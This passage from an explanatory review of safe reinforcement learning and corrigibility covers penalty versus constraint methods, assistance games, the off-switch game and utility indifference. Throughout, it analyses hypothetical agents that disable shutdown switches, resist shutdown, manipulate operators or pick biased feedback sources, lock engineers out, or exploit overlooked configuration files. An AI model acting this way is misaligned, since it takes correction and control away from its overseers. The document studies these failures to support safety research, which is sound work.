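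Nobody can calculate D and C for a realistic task, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The penalty is the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state, which treats C as 1. In a random environment, the penalty grows as the agent enters unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live grid. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and stress that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

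The 2023 experiments began with a small grid containing lava, in which a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. In 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their method, which learns the penalty, with an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained algorithms whose limit on violations was set to zero. Across 10 runs, the constrained algorithms earned about as much reward as the ordinary one and still failed relatively often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less reward.

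The constrained algorithms still produced failures when the constraint allowed none. This shows that they solve the constrained problem badly, but it doesn't settle whether a constraint is the right way to state the problem. The test also favoured the penalty method, because the researchers had modified the task so that any collision ended the episode.

The theorem requires that the agent collect no reward after a failure. It also needs a way to recognise unsafe states, and it covers only optimal policies. The grid example doesn't meet the first condition, because the agent goes on collecting points after a threshold is loosened. Other results relax this condition. *Safe Value Functions* allows reward after a failure and raises the minimum penalty to compensate, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies the penalty again at every step after the failure.

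The assumption that the agent acts optimally is harder to drop. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents rewarded during training for keeping some randomness in their choices. Even a very large penalty makes these agents only approximately safe.

### Risks too small for the penalty

Besanson gives a short counterexample to the idea that penalties can express strict rules. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it breaks the rule and incurs a penalty of M. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever ε is below G/(G + M). With G = 10 and M = 1,000, the agent accepts any risk below about 0.99%, and raising M to 1,000,000 only lowers that threshold to about 0.001%.

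Besanson overstates the result by introducing this as an environment in which every finite reward function fails. If the designer knows that the risk is 1%, a penalty above 990 deters the agent. Besanson's result and that of Nangue Tasse and colleagues are both correct, but they answer different questions. Besanson picks a risk small enough to defeat a penalty the designer has already chosen, while Nangue Tasse and colleagues choose a penalty to suit an environment whose smallest risk is already fixed.

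A power utility is closer to Besanson's position because it must set the penalty for a blackout before it knows what the agent will discover. If the agent finds a way to disable the check that gains it 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout, only a penalty above 10 million points would deter it. A fixed penalty could still work if the gain always shrank in proportion to the risk, but nothing guarantees that it does.

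An agent can reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk of a blackout for a useful gain, as people accept small risks every day, if it faces the choice only once and the penalty reflects the real cost of a blackout. Over 10,000 such choices, the chance of at least one blackout is about 1%. Some prohibitions also apply whatever the odds. For example, a utility that forbids its staff to falsify safety records forbids it even when they are unlikely to be caught.

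### What happens if the penalty is infinite

An infinite penalty removes the need to know the smallest risk, but it also gives any action that could cause the forbidden event an expected value of negative infinity. If opening a log file has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering a blackout, it scores the same as cutting the power on purpose, and the agent refuses to do either.

Refusing to act doesn't help if waiting is also risky. Equipment can fail while the agent does nothing, so inaction also scores minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing between its options. Capping the probability of a violation at zero causes a similar problem, because no policy satisfies the cap. Besanson recommends a zero cap for strict rules, and it works in his example because the safe action there carries no risk.

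Very large finite penalties cause milder forms of the same trouble. *CSPO* (2026) explains that with smooth penalty functions, the penalised problem usually becomes equivalent to the constrained one only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. Under further conditions, certain penalty functions with a sharp corner can achieve this at a finite weight. In practice, large weights make training updates noisier and can leave the agent too cautious to be useful.

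### Caps on expected cost

A constrained decision problem represents harm as a cost, separate from the reward. The agent maximises its expected total reward J_R while keeping its expected total cost J_C at or below a limit d. If the cost is 1 each time some event happens and 0 otherwise, d is the maximum expected number of times the event may happen.

A required frequency is easier to specify than a penalty. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and avoiding lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. When they added a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer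 search might have found some, but the designer knew the percentages from the start and had no similar way to know the weights.

The usual solution method combines the two accounts in a formula called the Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while the agent stays under it. Even after λ has settled at the right value, the constrained problem may not be equivalent to an ordinary reward problem with that penalty.

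The safety check example shows that a penalty cannot always replace a cap. With a cap of 0.5%, the best policy skips the check half the time and earns 5 points on average. With any penalty below 1,000, the agent always skips the check and breaks the cap. With any penalty above 1,000, it never skips the check and earns nothing. At exactly 1,000, every policy scores the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the right one. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the theorist Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that a penalty can replace a constraint the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary reward problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas a constrained problem may need a policy that sometimes chooses at random.

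*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no danger. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. If the reward gives both regions low weights, the robot visits the place in between as often as it can, which is half the time, and nothing makes it divide the remaining time evenly between the two regions. If one region has a high weight, the robot stays there permanently. If all three places have the same weight, any behaviour is optimal.

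Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address the limitation by letting the agent see the multipliers, which serve as a memory of how far each region has fallen behind. As a shortfall grows, the agent switches to a policy that repairs it. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs met them over 200,000 steps. The limitation therefore applies to a fixed reward that depends only on the original states and actions, and an agent with a suitable memory can overcome it.

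These examples bear on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite it to support their approach. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems that start with constraints. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

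The disagreement matters less for outright prohibitions than it seems to, because a flat prohibition is easier to write as a reward than a quota is. The coin flips arise because the cap lies between the lowest achievable risk and the risk the agent would take without the cap. If the designer wants the lowest achievable risk, and the environment has finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty will achieve it.

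A quota is also a poor substitute for a prohibition, because an agent can offset breaches in one place with good conduct in another. In Szepesvári's two-state example, an agent on the left breaks a rule by moving right, while an agent already on the right earns credit under the same rule. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the best policy breaks the rule in two-thirds of those starts. That share falls to one-third if the agent starts there 75% of the time, and to zero if it always does. Such offsetting is sensible for an emissions budget, but not for a rule against causing blackouts.

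Learned policies may not even meet the cap. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses a worst-case bound on how far an updated policy can exceed it. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000,000 at γ = 0.999. Real violations may be much smaller, but for a far-sighted agent the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

*FAITH* (2026) notes that with both penalties and multipliers, safety and task reward compete while the policy is learning, so an improvement in one can undo progress on the other. The alternative is to correct any unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, as in the safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018.

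### Can an optimiser hold a boundary?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that no amount of work on rewards could make them express a prohibition. The argument concerns language models trained with human feedback, a method that combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number. If accuracy adds 100 to the score and user satisfaction adds 10, Sarma writes, the system will sacrifice accuracy whenever this brings 101 units of satisfaction, and a boundary that gives way under enough pressure is only a strong preference. Sarma adds that a real agent must be able to stop when it reaches a boundary, whereas a maximiser moves on to its next-best option.

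The example depends on satisfaction being able to reach 101. If satisfaction can never exceed 10, the system will never accept a certain loss of accuracy, but it will accept a risk of that loss below 10%. The formula in *ROSARL* sets the penalty according to such limits. When the formula's conditions hold, an optimiser refuses every trade that its environment can offer.

Sarma could correctly answer that the refusal still depends on the size of the gains. If the agent encounters larger gains in deployment than its designers allowed for, it will take the prohibited action, so even a well-chosen penalty is not an enforced limit. This is a practical weakness of penalties for an agent with a long horizon, whose possible gains are hard to bound in advance.

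A lexicographic priority doesn't have this weakness. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives conditions under which two numbers can represent an agent's preferences, one for avoiding an unsafe outcome and one for everything else. The agent compares options on the second number only when they tie on the first. Nayebi's weighted safety goals approximate such an ordering with ordinary numbers, by weighting each goal so heavily that lower-priority goals can't outweigh it.

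Sarma also rejects lexicographic orderings, arguing that the agent must at some point stop improving the higher value and turn to the lower one, and that this point reveals how much of the lower value the agent would trade for the higher. A strict ordering has no such point, because the lower value matters only when options tie exactly on the higher one. It is therefore a counterexample to Sarma's claim that no form of optimisation avoids such trade-offs. A strict ordering is also nearly useless on the grid, because an agent following it would leave a city without power for a week to reduce the chance of some worse outcome by one in a trillion.

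In practice, a designer would add a tolerance, for instance by treating all risks below one in a million as equal. Sarma's objection does apply within the tolerance, because the agent will freely accept more risk there in exchange for more reward, but no gain will lead it to accept a risk above the tolerance.

The argument also assumes that maximising an objective determines everything a trained model does, which is not necessarily true once its parameters are frozen. Sarma makes a similar point about people. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced creatures with habits and inhibitions that can override the pursuit of reward. The argument does not rule out that training could leave comparable inhibitions in a model, and Anthropic's hard constraints depend on this possibility. Experiments are needed to determine how reliable such inhibitions are.

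Sarma accepts that an external filter can block an output, but calls this "external management, not internal governance". Sarma argues that optimisers lack the standing to bear responsibility, which is a different matter from whether they can operate safely. The more useful point for safety is Sarma's claim that norms apply to unforeseen situations, while a filter enforces a finite list of rules.

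### Keeping a rule or minimising breaches

Even a penalty of the right size may express the wrong prohibition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights violations as bad outcomes to be minimised and treating rights as "side constraints" on what one may do. Someone who minimises violations will commit one to prevent five, but someone who respects a side constraint will not, even though more violations occur as a result.

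Suppose the utility function subtracts 10 points for every loosened threshold, whoever loosens it. The agent predicts that an engineer is about to loosen five thresholds, and that it can prevent this by loosening one itself. It would lose 10 points by loosening one and 50 by doing nothing, so it loosens one. It would score even higher by locking the engineer out of the system, so a penalty meant to keep the agent away from the thresholds gives it a reason to take control of them.

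This problem does not appear in the theorem in *ROSARL* because unsafe states there end the task, so an agent can't accept one breach to prevent five. When the task can continue after a breach, the two readings of the prohibition can require different actions.

Penalising the agent only for thresholds it loosens itself removes its incentive to influence the engineer. But it would still loosen one threshold today to avoid having to loosen two tomorrow. A reward that stops permanently after the agent's first breach removes that incentive too, because later breaches lose no further reward and an early first breach forfeits more than a late one. A reward function can therefore express something close to a side constraint, provided it tracks the agent's own past actions rather than only scoring the state of the world. A filter enforces the prohibition more directly by removing the forbidden action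 at every step, whatever the agent expects to happen later.

Side constraints can stop an agent from preventing harm. An agent forbidden to change the thresholds will not change one even to prevent a blackout. Nozick left open whether his constraints should give way to prevent a catastrophe. There is a good case for not letting a machine decide when that exception applies, because its predictions may be wrong or someone may have deceived it.

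### Detecting what is forbidden

All of these methods need a way to recognise the forbidden event. The algorithm in *ROSARL* applies its penalty only after a check finds that the new state is unsafe. Roy and colleagues' method needs a signal that the character is in the lava. Besanson's system let through no breaches of its strict rules in a simulated purchasing task, but that result depends on the assumption that the checks identified every breach correctly.

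A reward function can penalise an event after it happens, as long as it happens in training or in a simulator, but a filter has to allow or block an action before its result is known. This is simple when the action itself is prohibited, such as writing to the threshold settings. To forbid "any action that leads to a blackout", the filter would have to predict which actions lead to blackouts.

Detection errors can weaken a filter on actions much more than a penalty in the reward function. Suppose a detector misses 1% of breaches at random. A penalty of 1,000,000 then has an expected value of 990,000, which deters the agent almost as strongly. A filter that uses the same detector lets through one attempt in a hundred on average, so an agent that is free to retry has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

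Systematic errors in the detector defeat both the penalty and the filter. If the detector watches the threshold settings but overlooks a configuration file that has the same effect, the agent incurs no penalty for using the file and the filter never blocks it. The agent's search will tend to find the file if using it increases its reward. The utility therefore has to find out that the file exists whichever method it chooses.

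## Learning the objective from people while acting

If the agent can learn what the utility wants as it works, the utility does not have to list every dangerous file before the agent starts. This is the strongest reply to the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, which covers only objectives fixed in advance. An agent that is unsure of its objective has reasons to ask questions, watch what people do and let them stop it, but how long those reasons last depends on what the agent assumes about people.

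### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the standard model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and revises it as the human acts.

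Suppose the grid agent sees that an engineer could easily avoid an outage by loosening a threshold but chooses not to. This is evidence that the utility company values the threshold, even though nobody has written that down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is also a way to infer values from an expert's behaviour, but it assumes the expert is working alone. In an assistance game, the human may act partly to teach the machine, which may itself act partly to learn the human's objective.

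### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this model to ask when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the grid agent has prepared a software change that gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 20 points with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off yields 0. If the agent waits for a human who always judges correctly, only good changes go ahead, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human instead blocks 20% of good changes and approves 20% of bad ones, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

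| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the agent than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof requires the human's choice to depend on the value of the action. If the choice were random, waiting would only mix the results of acting and switching off, so it could never beat the better of the two.

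In the last row, the agent stops deferring. With these payoffs, it acts alone once its confidence passes 89% if the error rate is 20%, or 99.5% if the error rate is 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes ignore its passenger. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Ignoring the human does no harm on average if the agent's beliefs are right. When the agent is 95% confident that a change is good, the human would press the switch 23% of the time, and 83% of those presses would stop a good change. Overriding a press gains about 4.8 points on average.

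The agent's high confidence is dangerous if it rests on weak evidence. The agent may have started at 60% and then counted approvals from two engineers as independent checks, each with a 20% error rate. Each approval multiplies the odds by four, which raises the agent's confidence to 96%. But if both engineers skimmed a summary and signed, their approvals carry almost no information and the real chance is still about 60%. Acting then loses 2 points on average, whereas a proper review would have gained 3.2.

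Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating an agent's uncertainty about its objective strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### Errors the agent's uncertainty leaves out

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a programming error that makes an agent overvalue a risky action. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it either gains 2 or loses 50, while a safe action gains 1. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the agent calculates that the risky action gains either 2 or 54.

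The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because that action looks better to it for both values of θ. The fault and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the action then loses 50 points, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average result is negative however well she plays. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the agent treats it as evidence about θ, and no value of θ makes shutting down look best.

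Carey's agent is uncertain about some things, but it doesn't consider that there might be a sign error. The error violates the earlier theorems' assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct given its evidence. A designer could add sign errors to the possibilities the agent considers, but Carey replies that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

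Another remedy, proposed by Milli and colleagues, is to test the model first by having the agent obey orders for a trial period and take over only if its model predicts those orders well. Carey's counterexample is an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts the human's orders perfectly throughout the trial, then performs the bad action every time.

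If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can win Carey's game again, with an average of 0.9 points. This works only if the agent can't avoid the situations in which the command takes effect. Carey therefore recommends a form of enforced action limit, a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

Deference can also fail without any programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows the side or the top. The person wants A and puts the block at the side. If the robot assumes the person is building and not signalling, it infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block there half the time,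 so it doubles the odds of A. A robot that started with a 30% belief in A therefore reaches only 46% and completes shape B.

If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, nothing the person does can prevent this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem with a robot that reads actions as deliberate signals. It reasons that a person who wanted B would have signalled it by placing the block on top, so a block at the side means A. They prove that this method gives the best joint behaviour in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Many real goals have no such action, and some earlier researchers worried that the method misleads the robot when people are not trying to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it still makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

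### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that another source could change the result. Suppose the grid agent could disable the switch, study the utility's records and learn for certain whether the change is good, with 1 point deducted for doing so. It would get 6 − 1 = 5 points, which is worse than waiting for a perfect judge but better than the 3.2 from waiting for one who errs 20% of the time.

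*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, turns this into a general objection. In its example, people try to switch an agent off, and the agent infers that its current goal is wrong and that one of two others must be right. A compromise between the two would score 40, and people working without the agent would score 60 on the right one. If these were the only options, the agent should accept shutdown. But if it could avoid shutdown, observe people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal with all its skill, it might score 100. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

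According to Arbital, the agent defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the right goal. Designing the agent so that it can't learn the goal by observing people would therefore also remove its reason to defer to them.

Defenders of assistance games can accept the calculation but question whether the result is a disaster. If the right goal is one of the two and the agent reads the evidence correctly, people get 100 instead of 60. If people also care about staying in control, the right goal includes this, and resisting shutdown scores badly under it.

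This reply works only if the true objective is among the possibilities the agent considers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that fails this condition because it is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips and uncertain only about humanity's favourite colour for them. It is eager to learn the colour, but no evidence would make it doubt the paperclips. Once it knows the colour, it has no reason to ask people anything more.

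The objection therefore identifies the same weakness as Carey's. If the true objective is not among those the agent considers possible, the agent will settle on a wrong one, and if it can predict this, it may act accordingly from the start. Uncertainty about the objective can delay the need for a correct prior but does not remove it. The length of the delay depends on how easily the agent can learn from sources other than the person who can switch it off.

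### When the human can't see everything

The original game also assumes that the human knows whatever the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the main example, an agent has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she is running, and the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

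| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best arrangement has the agent bypass the off switch half the time, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

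Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a version with three operating systems, the agent always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Slightly widening the communication channel can also reduce deference, but an agent that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

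Bypassing the human raises her expected payoff in these examples, so the agent isn't acting against her interests. However, the examples show that a designer who wants an agent that always asks may have to give up some reward. Monitoring also becomes harder, because someone watching the agent run code without asking can't tell whether its private information justifies this or its objective is wrong. Garber and colleagues consider only a single decision, with a rational human whom the agent can consult without penalty.

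*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would want it to. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed, which fails if an engineer talks to a colleague out of the agent's hearing. Another is that the human never requests shutdown needlessly.

### Influencing the feedback

An agent that learns its objective from people can also affect what they tell it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an agent that updates its values is in effect selecting the values it will end up with. If some values are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may have a reason to steer the process towards those.

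Which person an agent asks about its objective depends on how its score is defined. Suppose a utility company is equally likely to care most about preventing outages or about protecting equipment. The agent can score 100 for preventing outages if that is the company's main aim, 40 for protecting equipment if that is, and nothing for serving the wrong aim. It can ask either an impartial manager or one who always answers "outages".

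| How the agent's score is defined | Impartial manager | Biased manager |
|---|---|---|
| By the answer it receives | 70 | 100 |
| By what the utility really wants | 70 | 50 |

An agent scored by the answer it gets picks the biased manager, whereas one scored by what the utility really wants prefers an honest answer, because it learns nothing from the biased manager. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) claim this as the main advantage of assistance games over training on human ratings, which can reward an assistant for fooling the raters.

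The advantage depends on the agent understanding how it influences people's feedback. If managers judge a change only by a dashboard that the agent maintains, their approval is weak evidence that the change is good. An agent that overlooks this will give their approval too much weight.

Even a correct model does not always prevent tampering. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Emmons and colleagues that an agent in an assistance game can have a reason to interfere with what the human observes. Their own paper contains a similar case, in which a person decides without considering why the agent chose to ask her. Extra information can lead her to worse decisions, so an agent trying to help might prefer her to have less of it. She would then also be less likely to notice a mistake in the agent's objective.

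### Assistants built on these ideas

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and both lose a point for each incorrect placement or removal.

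A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because it had to learn to guess the plan and act on the guess at the same time. Most early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of a neural network predicts the plan, another predicts the player's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose the assistant's move.

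The method also needs a simulated player to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning because the model alone built more slowly than real people. They then tested several assistants with this simulated player on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
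|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other blocks with the same fault. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with one trained fully on human ratings, because it is hard for people to rate a single action, such as a step to the left.

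These results show that the approach can work at scale, but not that it makes an agent safe. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited the task. The experiment did not test shutdown. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building.

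They suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The judge would then be a proxy objective with its own errors. How the simulated user is built also affects the assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that larger simulators produced better assistants if trained on real users' messages, but not if merely told to play a user.

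*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows for goals that change during a conversation. For example, a shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later rule out dairy. The system keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, has a language model compare them in pairs, and acts on the most likely one. It matched users' wishes better than systems without such a list in shopping, household and coding tasks, though most of the users were simulated. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the system's inferences are optimal.

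*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives firmer guarantees for a simpler, repeated version of the game. Its algorithms approach at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, turn out to be the same.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) keeps the ordinary reward function but gives it less weight where it seems unreliable. The agent trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and also collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. When the networks or the annotators disagree about an action, the agent gives that action less weight. In a study with nine comparison methods, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and kept safety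 violations near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings.

The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with visible disagreement. The noise test suits the method because random noise produces disagreement. But if three engineers all overlook the configuration file that controls the thresholds, their ratings agree and the agent gets no signal to be cautious.

### Late feedback and permanent mistakes

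An agent with a longer horizon will wait longer for a review. For the agent that is 95% sure of its change, a perfect review is worth 9.5 points and acting at once is worth 8.5. It will wait at most one step for the review with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 111 steps with a factor of 0.999.

The same far-sightedness increases the value lost in a mistaken shutdown. Suppose the agent's work is worth either +10 or −20 at every step, and a human who errs 1% of the time reviews it before each step. Suppose also that a shutdown is permanent. The agent must decide at the start whether to disable the switch, and later steps count as much as earlier ones.

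| Steps of work | Expected total if the work is good and the switch stays | Total if the work is good and the agent disables the switch | Confidence above which disabling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95 | 100 | 97.4% |
| 100 | 628 | 1,000 | 84.3% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10,000 | 68.9% |

Over 1,000 steps, even a careful reviewer will almost certainly stop a good agent by mistake, so an agent only 70% sure of its goal does better, by its own estimate, without the switch. Most of this effect comes from shutdown being permanent. If the utility can restart the agent at the next step, a mistaken press of the switch loses only 10 points, and the threshold returns to 99.5% for each decision.

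Feedback on long tasks tends to come late. If the effects of a change show up only after 100 steps, and each step carries a 0.1% risk of permanent damage, the chance of damage before the first feedback arrives is 9.5%. Waiting for clearer evidence has drawbacks too. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer people's goals as they act, describes this trade-off on short tasks, where a late guess limits how much the assistant can help and an early wrong one can carry a large penalty.

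When an assistant misplaces a block in Minecraft, the player can break it, and the assistant learns from the correction. A burnt-out transformer on the grid is harder to fix, so an assistance-game agent that knows a change might destroy equipment has a strong reason to ask before making it. If the agent's model ignores that possibility, the agent won't ask, and people will correct it only after the equipment has failed.

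## Building an agent that accepts correction

An assistance-game agent accepts correction only while it believes that people know something about the objective that it doesn't. Other researchers have tried to make an agent do so even when its beliefs about the objective are wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite the reasons a rational agent has to resist. A corrigible agent lets its makers alter it or switch it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any system it builds must also be corrigible.

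### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study the problem through a shutdown button, which is the crudest form of correction. They look for an objective under which the agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses the button
2. has no incentive to stop people pressing it
3. has no incentive to press it or to get someone else to press it
4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
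5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

They knew of no objective that met all five. They argue that penalties for deception don't work, because the agent still gains from misleading people and so has a reason to look for methods that its definition of deception misses. They also warn against building an agent that wants to resist but can't, since a clever agent may get round limits that looked solid to its makers. This is a serious objection to relying on enforced limits alone, but a weaker one to using them as a backstop while nobody knows how to remove the incentive to resist.

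The simplest approach is to assign a value to shutdown, but that value has to be almost exactly right. Suppose the grid agent's work is worth 10 points if nobody presses the button, operators press it half the time, and shutdown is worth s points. The agent can manipulate the operators, but doing so lowers the value of its work to 9 points. It can reassure them so that they press the button only 10% of the time, or alarm them so that they press it 90% of the time. It reassures them if s is below 7.75, alarms them if s is above 10.25, and leaves them alone in between. If manipulation lowers the work's value by only 0.01 points, the safe range for s shrinks to between 9.98 and 10.00. Even a small change in the value the agent expects from its work can then leave s outside the safe range.

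### Utility indifference

A technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, recalculates the value of shutdown for every action. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

When someone presses the shutdown button, the correction gives the agent the value it would have expected from carrying on, minus the value it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because nothing it does from then on changes the correction.

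The problem is that before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose it writes a program to control heavy switching equipment, and making the program obey the stop command takes an extra second. The agent won't take that second, because if equipment that keeps running would lower U_S after a press, the correction fully makes up for the loss.

The agent can also gain by "managing the news". In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility given no press rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the condition against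 causing its own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They consider the problem of successors harder, because compensating the agent for shutdown is central to the method. Their conditions also don't specify how much ordinary work an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient. An agent that put this obedience before all other work might spend all its resources repeatedly checking its own switch.

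Later papers report more success. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards and claims that they meet all five conditions. It also mentions an agent that provably meets them but is still less corrigible than people would like. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. It scores the agent using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by actually preventing them.

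### An impossibility result and its assumptions

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about single rewards. Proposition 1 of the paper, whose latest version appeared in February 2026, holds that no agent maximising the discounted sum of one reward can meet all five conditions across a certain class of environments. These environments have three features:

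- Shutdown leads to a reward of zero forever.
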